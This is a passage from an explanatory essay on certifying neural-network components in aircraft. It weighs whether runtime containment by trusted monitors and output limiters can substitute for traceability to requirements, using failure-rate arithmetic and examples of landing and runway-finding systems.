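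That program faces a much stricter requirement. Suppose the network gives a wrong answer or none on one landing in 10,000, and the aircraft makes one landing per flight hour. To keep catastrophic failures to one in a billion hours, the backup can fail no more than once in every 100,000 times it has to take over, including in crosswinds and on wet runways. It also needs an early warning, because an aircraft 2 degrees off course moves sideways at about 2 metres a second. During a wait of ten cycles, the aircraft drifts 2 metres if the computer runs ten cycles a second and 21 metres if it runs one.

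If no simple backup can keep the aircraft on the runway, containment can't replace the other evidence. The developer would have to show that the network itself almost never fails, which would take about 3 billion landings without a failure if done by testing alone. If a trusted program could find and follow the centreline as well as the network, the network would be unnecessary. Containment is most useful as a substitute when a trusted function can do the job badly, but well enough to end the flight or the landing safely.

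### What each side can answer

Supporters of replacing traceability with containment can point out that tracing never proved the absence of unintended function. DO-178C, as Cofer quotes it, asks for verification that "provides confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". A program that traces fully to a wrong requirement will still do the wrong thing. A monitor that watches the aircraft can catch that error, as well as a hardware fault or a corrupted measurement, because it checks the result rather than the cause. Authorities also let human pilots fly, although nobody can trace their decisions to requirements, and automatic ground collision avoidance, which uses the same kind of architecture, has saved some of them.

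A good argument for allowing containment only as a supplement is that engineers write the hazard list before they know what the network has learned, and a monitor doesn't protect against hazards missing from that list. Tracing a conventional program, by contrast, starts from the finished code and requires an explanation for each of its finite number of lines. A network developer who skips the work on data, testing and robustness loses the best chances to discover strange behaviour in time to add it to the list. EASA holds that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and by this argument an unexamined network under a monitor would lower them.

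Supporters of substitution can narrow that gap by listing outputs instead of behaviours. A steering network can affect the aircraft only through the steering angle. If a trusted limiter restricts the angle and how fast it can change, engineers can work out every movement the network could cause at 6 metres a second. That analysis would include violent weaving even if nobody had foreseen that bright sunlight could cause it.

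This reply is convincing for a component with a few physical outputs, but much less so for the runway finder, whose output is a picture for the pilot. The harm depends on what the pilot believes and does next, and engineers cannot list every way a plausible but wrong picture might mislead someone.
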